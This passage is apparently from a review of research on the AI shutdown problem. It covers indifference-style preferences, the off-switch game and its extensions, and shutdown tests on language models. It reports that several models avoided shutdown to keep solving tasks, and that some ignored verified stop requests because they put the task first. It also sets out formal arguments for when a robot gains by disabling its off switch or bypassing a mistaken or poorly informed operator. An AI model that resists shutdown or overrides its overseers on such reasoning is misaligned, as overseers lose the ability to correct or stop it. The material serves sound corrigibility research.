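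Elliott Thornley proposed in 2025 to change the agent's preferences instead. The agent can prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one. When it is unsure how long it will run, it chooses as if the probabilities of the different lengths did not matter. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises the idea in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

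The agent in the earlier example earns 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if someone shuts it down, with an even chance of each. It can give up 1 point to cut the chance of shutdown to 1 percent, and an ordinary agent would do so. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. It leaves the switch alone because that earns 2 points rather than 1 in a short run and 10 rather than 9 in a long run. Unlike with an agent that believes it won't be shut down, how well a short run goes still affects its choices, so it has some reason to prepare for one.

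Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. When an agent can choose how long its run lasts, the training rewards it for choosing at random. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. In one example, a game lasts two steps, and the agent can add three more and collect an extra coin. It does so only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that extends its run whenever doing so earns more reward will also block its off switch for the same reason.

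### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes a 2026 study of whether language models stop when told to. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

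Thorstad thinks that this says little about catastrophic risk, because it is one study of one task, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda in which resistance disappeared once they told three models exactly how to shut themselves down. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Models trying to preserve themselves would probably have kept resisting, so this suggests that confusion about the instructions explains much of the behaviour.

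*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this ambiguity. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and gives the model a tool to check whether the request carries its operator's signature. The study tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' conversations. With six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, this made 63,000 tests. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a separate test without the signature tool, in which 32 unauthorised requests were hidden in files and query results, so stopping was the mistake.

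| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature tool | Stopped by hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
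| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance went away once models could check who was asking. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Fable 5's rate fell from 23 percent to zero. But doubt about the sender does not explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 61 percent came after the tool had confirmed the signature, and in about a quarter of their explanations the models said they put the task first. Biyani and colleagues note that the test covers only what a model does once a request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score.

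None of these results confirms or refutes the 2016 theorems. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption takes over the agent's actions, whereas a language model reads a request and must carry it out itself. The theorems also concern how repeated interruptions during training affect a policy, but these experiments tested models that had already been trained. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one of them, and compare the two after the interruptions stop. The outcome is hard to predict from the theorems. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues list, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification.

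## The off-switch game, in which the agent is unsure of its objective

In the review's third approach, uncertainty, the agent treats a press of the off switch as evidence about what the human wants. The approach uses CIRL, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the shutdown problem to a single round of such a game.

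### Three moves

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

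The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the expected value of deferring, and the second is the expected value of the better of the robot's other two options. The robot does best by deferring when Δ is positive.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 7, and Δ is 3. The whole gain comes from the bad cases, in which the human prevents a loss of 10.

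Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good does better to defer, which is worth 9.9, than to act, which is worth 9.8. The researchers compare the result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is whether U is above or below zero.

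The robot can learn about U from the human's decision whether to press the switch only if that decision depends on U. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2 and the robot should act at once, just as it should protect itself from being switched off by lightning. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

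### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e* = 7 − 10*e*, so the robot does better by bypassing the human once *e* exceeds 0.3. The stakes are the same either way in this example, so the better choice depends on who is wrong less often, and a robot that acts on its own is wrong 30 percent of the time. The review states this limit only in general terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

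Their own model of error is more realistic, because the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance of allowing an action is π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is close to zero the human almost never errs, and when it is very large the human chooses at random. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

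Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, in which the human reverses the choice that the robot would have made alone. |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss from corrections if they happened at random. π′, the slope of π, measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. σ²E[π′] is the robot's gain from the human's choices tending to follow U, and it depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is. With a μ of 4 and a human who never errs, Δ is about 2.3 when σ is 10, 0.6 when σ is 5 and 0.02 when σ is 2. A confident robot therefore has only a slight reason to defer even to a perfect human, and a low error rate would remove that reason.

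*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any belief and any pattern of error. Everitt and Hutter, two of the review's authors, worked on this paper. The paper's list of approaches to corrigibility includes one that the review leaves out, in which agents prefer to be shut down and switch themselves off as soon as they can do damage.

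In this version the robot needs only five numbers. They are the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. Let *f* be the chance that the human stops a good action and *g* the chance that the human allows a bad one. In the running example, deferring is then worth 7(1 − *f*) − 3*g*. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.)

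Of the two kinds of human error, only stopping good actions gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch. If a cautious human stops every bad action but also half the good ones, deferring is worth 3.5, less than the 4 the robot gets by acting without asking. If a careless human allows everything, deferring is also worth 4, so the robot loses nothing by it. This is awkward because an operator who cares about safety will probably lean towards caution.

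Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise utility. The model has only two options, so choosing wrongly is the same as minimising utility, and this objection doesn't affect the numbers. Their more serious objection is that the robot in this model never learns what the human wants. In their version, the human first tells the robot some preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about that function.

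### The price of uncertainty

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells robots to customers with different tastes, where each robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The robots were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

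Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. If the robot in the running example could find out for free whether the action is good, it could expect 7 points, compared with 6 for deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time. It would therefore have a reason to keep that human away from the switch while it investigates. Uncertainty about the goal supports deference only while the human knows something that the robot can't find out another way.

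### Whether to obey a mistaken human

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend some disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which is part of the dispute that the review mentions. In their model, the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, so earlier orders can outweigh a mistaken one. They prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the human never errs. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

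Milli and colleagues then tested robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model left out things the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to err on the side of obedience until the models are better. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that more observation will not always settle what the human wants, because a robot can stay unsure between two goals if the human's action is optimal for both.

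Carey gives an example in which the robot's model can have a sign error. A safe action is worth 1 point. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. The resulting 5 percent chance of losing 50 points lowers the expected score by 2.5. The robot can gain at most 2 points, so the human would do better not to use it at all.

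Carey then considers a robot that is hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which scores 0.9 points on average. But if the robot can avoid situations in which the button works, a faulty one will, and the expected score becomes negative again.

The two papers are consistent, because the theorem by Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot's model of the human's rewards is correct, and Carey's example violates this assumption. For everyday orders, the case for some disobedience is reasonable, because people often misspeak and the robot may have plenty of evidence about what they want. Carey's argument is stronger for a shutdown command. People are most likely to need the button when the robot's model is wrong, and a robot that uses the same model to decide whether to obey can't be expected to detect the error.

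Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model would have led it to do what the human ordered. If not, it keeps obeying. Carey replies with an example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It records both as the same action, so its predictions look perfect. After the trial period it always chooses the bad one, so if the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down again.

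Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible. Ideally, a small, verified module would override the robot's actions, and the robot would have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL but does not build one.

### What guaranteed deference assumes

Even a robot with an accurate model may decide not to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. The robot thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values in that range equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. Her answer could be misleading if the robot mishears her, or if she lies or deceives herself. If this happens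 with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

The robot in this example still values information. The theorem about free information applies to an agent that can ignore what it learns, but a robot that defers has to do what the human says. If 2 percent of answers are misleading, the robot would be willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

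Neth adds that some agents would not want the information. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly.

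These arguments show only that deference is not guaranteed, and Neth accepts that a robot might defer most of the time. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify the right reward function. If the robot's deference depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) again assumes a human who never makes a reasoning mistake, but no longer assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In one example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each. Not running it has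 a value of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2, so the average payoff is 1. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The human's refusals are rational but poorly informed, and the assistant avoids them much as the robot in the running example avoids a cautious operator.

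Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Improvements that fall short of either condition can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human has less control. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect on deferring.

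Their model has a single round and assumes that the human and the assistant share payoffs and that asking carries no penalty. They report that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the original result depends on feedback carrying no penalty. In the running example, deferring to a human who never errs is worth 3 points more than acting, so the robot stops asking if the penalty for a question is more than 3 points.

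Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so a robot that bypasses the switch to raise the human's payoff is not necessarily doing its job. This is Carey's concern again, since an off switch is meant to protect people when the robot's objective is wrong.

### Ranking deference above the task

Some later designs reward deference directly, so that it no longer depends on what the agent expects to learn. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores and has it maximise their weighted sum. In descending order of weight, the scores reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task score has upper and lower limits, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up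 for a failure to defer.

Suppose the task has a weight of 1 and deference has a weight of 50, and the robot's deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone. In the running example, if the human is always wrong, deferring is worth −3 on the task and acting is worth 4. Deferring loses the robot 7 points on the task but gains it 100 on deference, so it defers. It would still defer if the task score had the wrong sign, provided the deference weight is large enough relative to the task payoffs. Nayebi's proof for a single round therefore needs no assumption about the human's competence or about what the human and the robot each know.

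The drawback of this robustness is that the ideal agent asks for approval whenever it can, so the human has to judge every proposal. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility alone does not ensure that people benefit, since an agent that stays obedient despite human error can still do harm if its operator approves the wrong actions. To guarantee a benefit in the single round, Nayebi assumes that shutdown itself does no harm on average and that the human stops any action that looks worse than shutdown.

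Nayebi extends the proofs to many rounds and to scores the agent has learned imperfectly, with a limit on the probability of failure that depends on the size of the errors. The guarantee of benefit is weak here because it holds only if the lowest task score is at least as high as the most a single step can earn. The deference score also has to be accurate, so Carey's sign error would still be dangerous if it occurred in that score.

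Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that ordinary numerical utilities cannot rank shutdown high enough. They start from a theorem by Thornley that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer its button pressed or unpressed, and will act on that preference. They prove a version of it, assuming that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of those about the task. To avoid this result, they make the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better if the human says "shut down" and staying on is better if the human says "don't shut down".

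Disobeying must then never be worthwhile, however much it would help the task. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning enough small gains add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

Nayebi calls the weighted sum lexicographic too, but it uses ordinary numbers and works only because the task score is limited. With the weights above, the agent would disobey if a task offered more than 100 extra points for doing so. Ordinary utilities are therefore enough if designers can limit the task score in advance, and the argument by Benavoli and colleagues applies when they can't.

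Benavoli and colleagues concede that a robot would find it hard to learn such a ranking from examples of people's preferences. They suggest that language models could likewise rank the developer's instructions (the system prompt) strictly above the user's. Current models do not reliably do this. In shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Benavoli and colleagues cite, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

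A strict ranking can also make the robot too careful. If one plan is even a billionth more likely than another to end in obedience, the robot has to choose it, no matter how much this harms the task.
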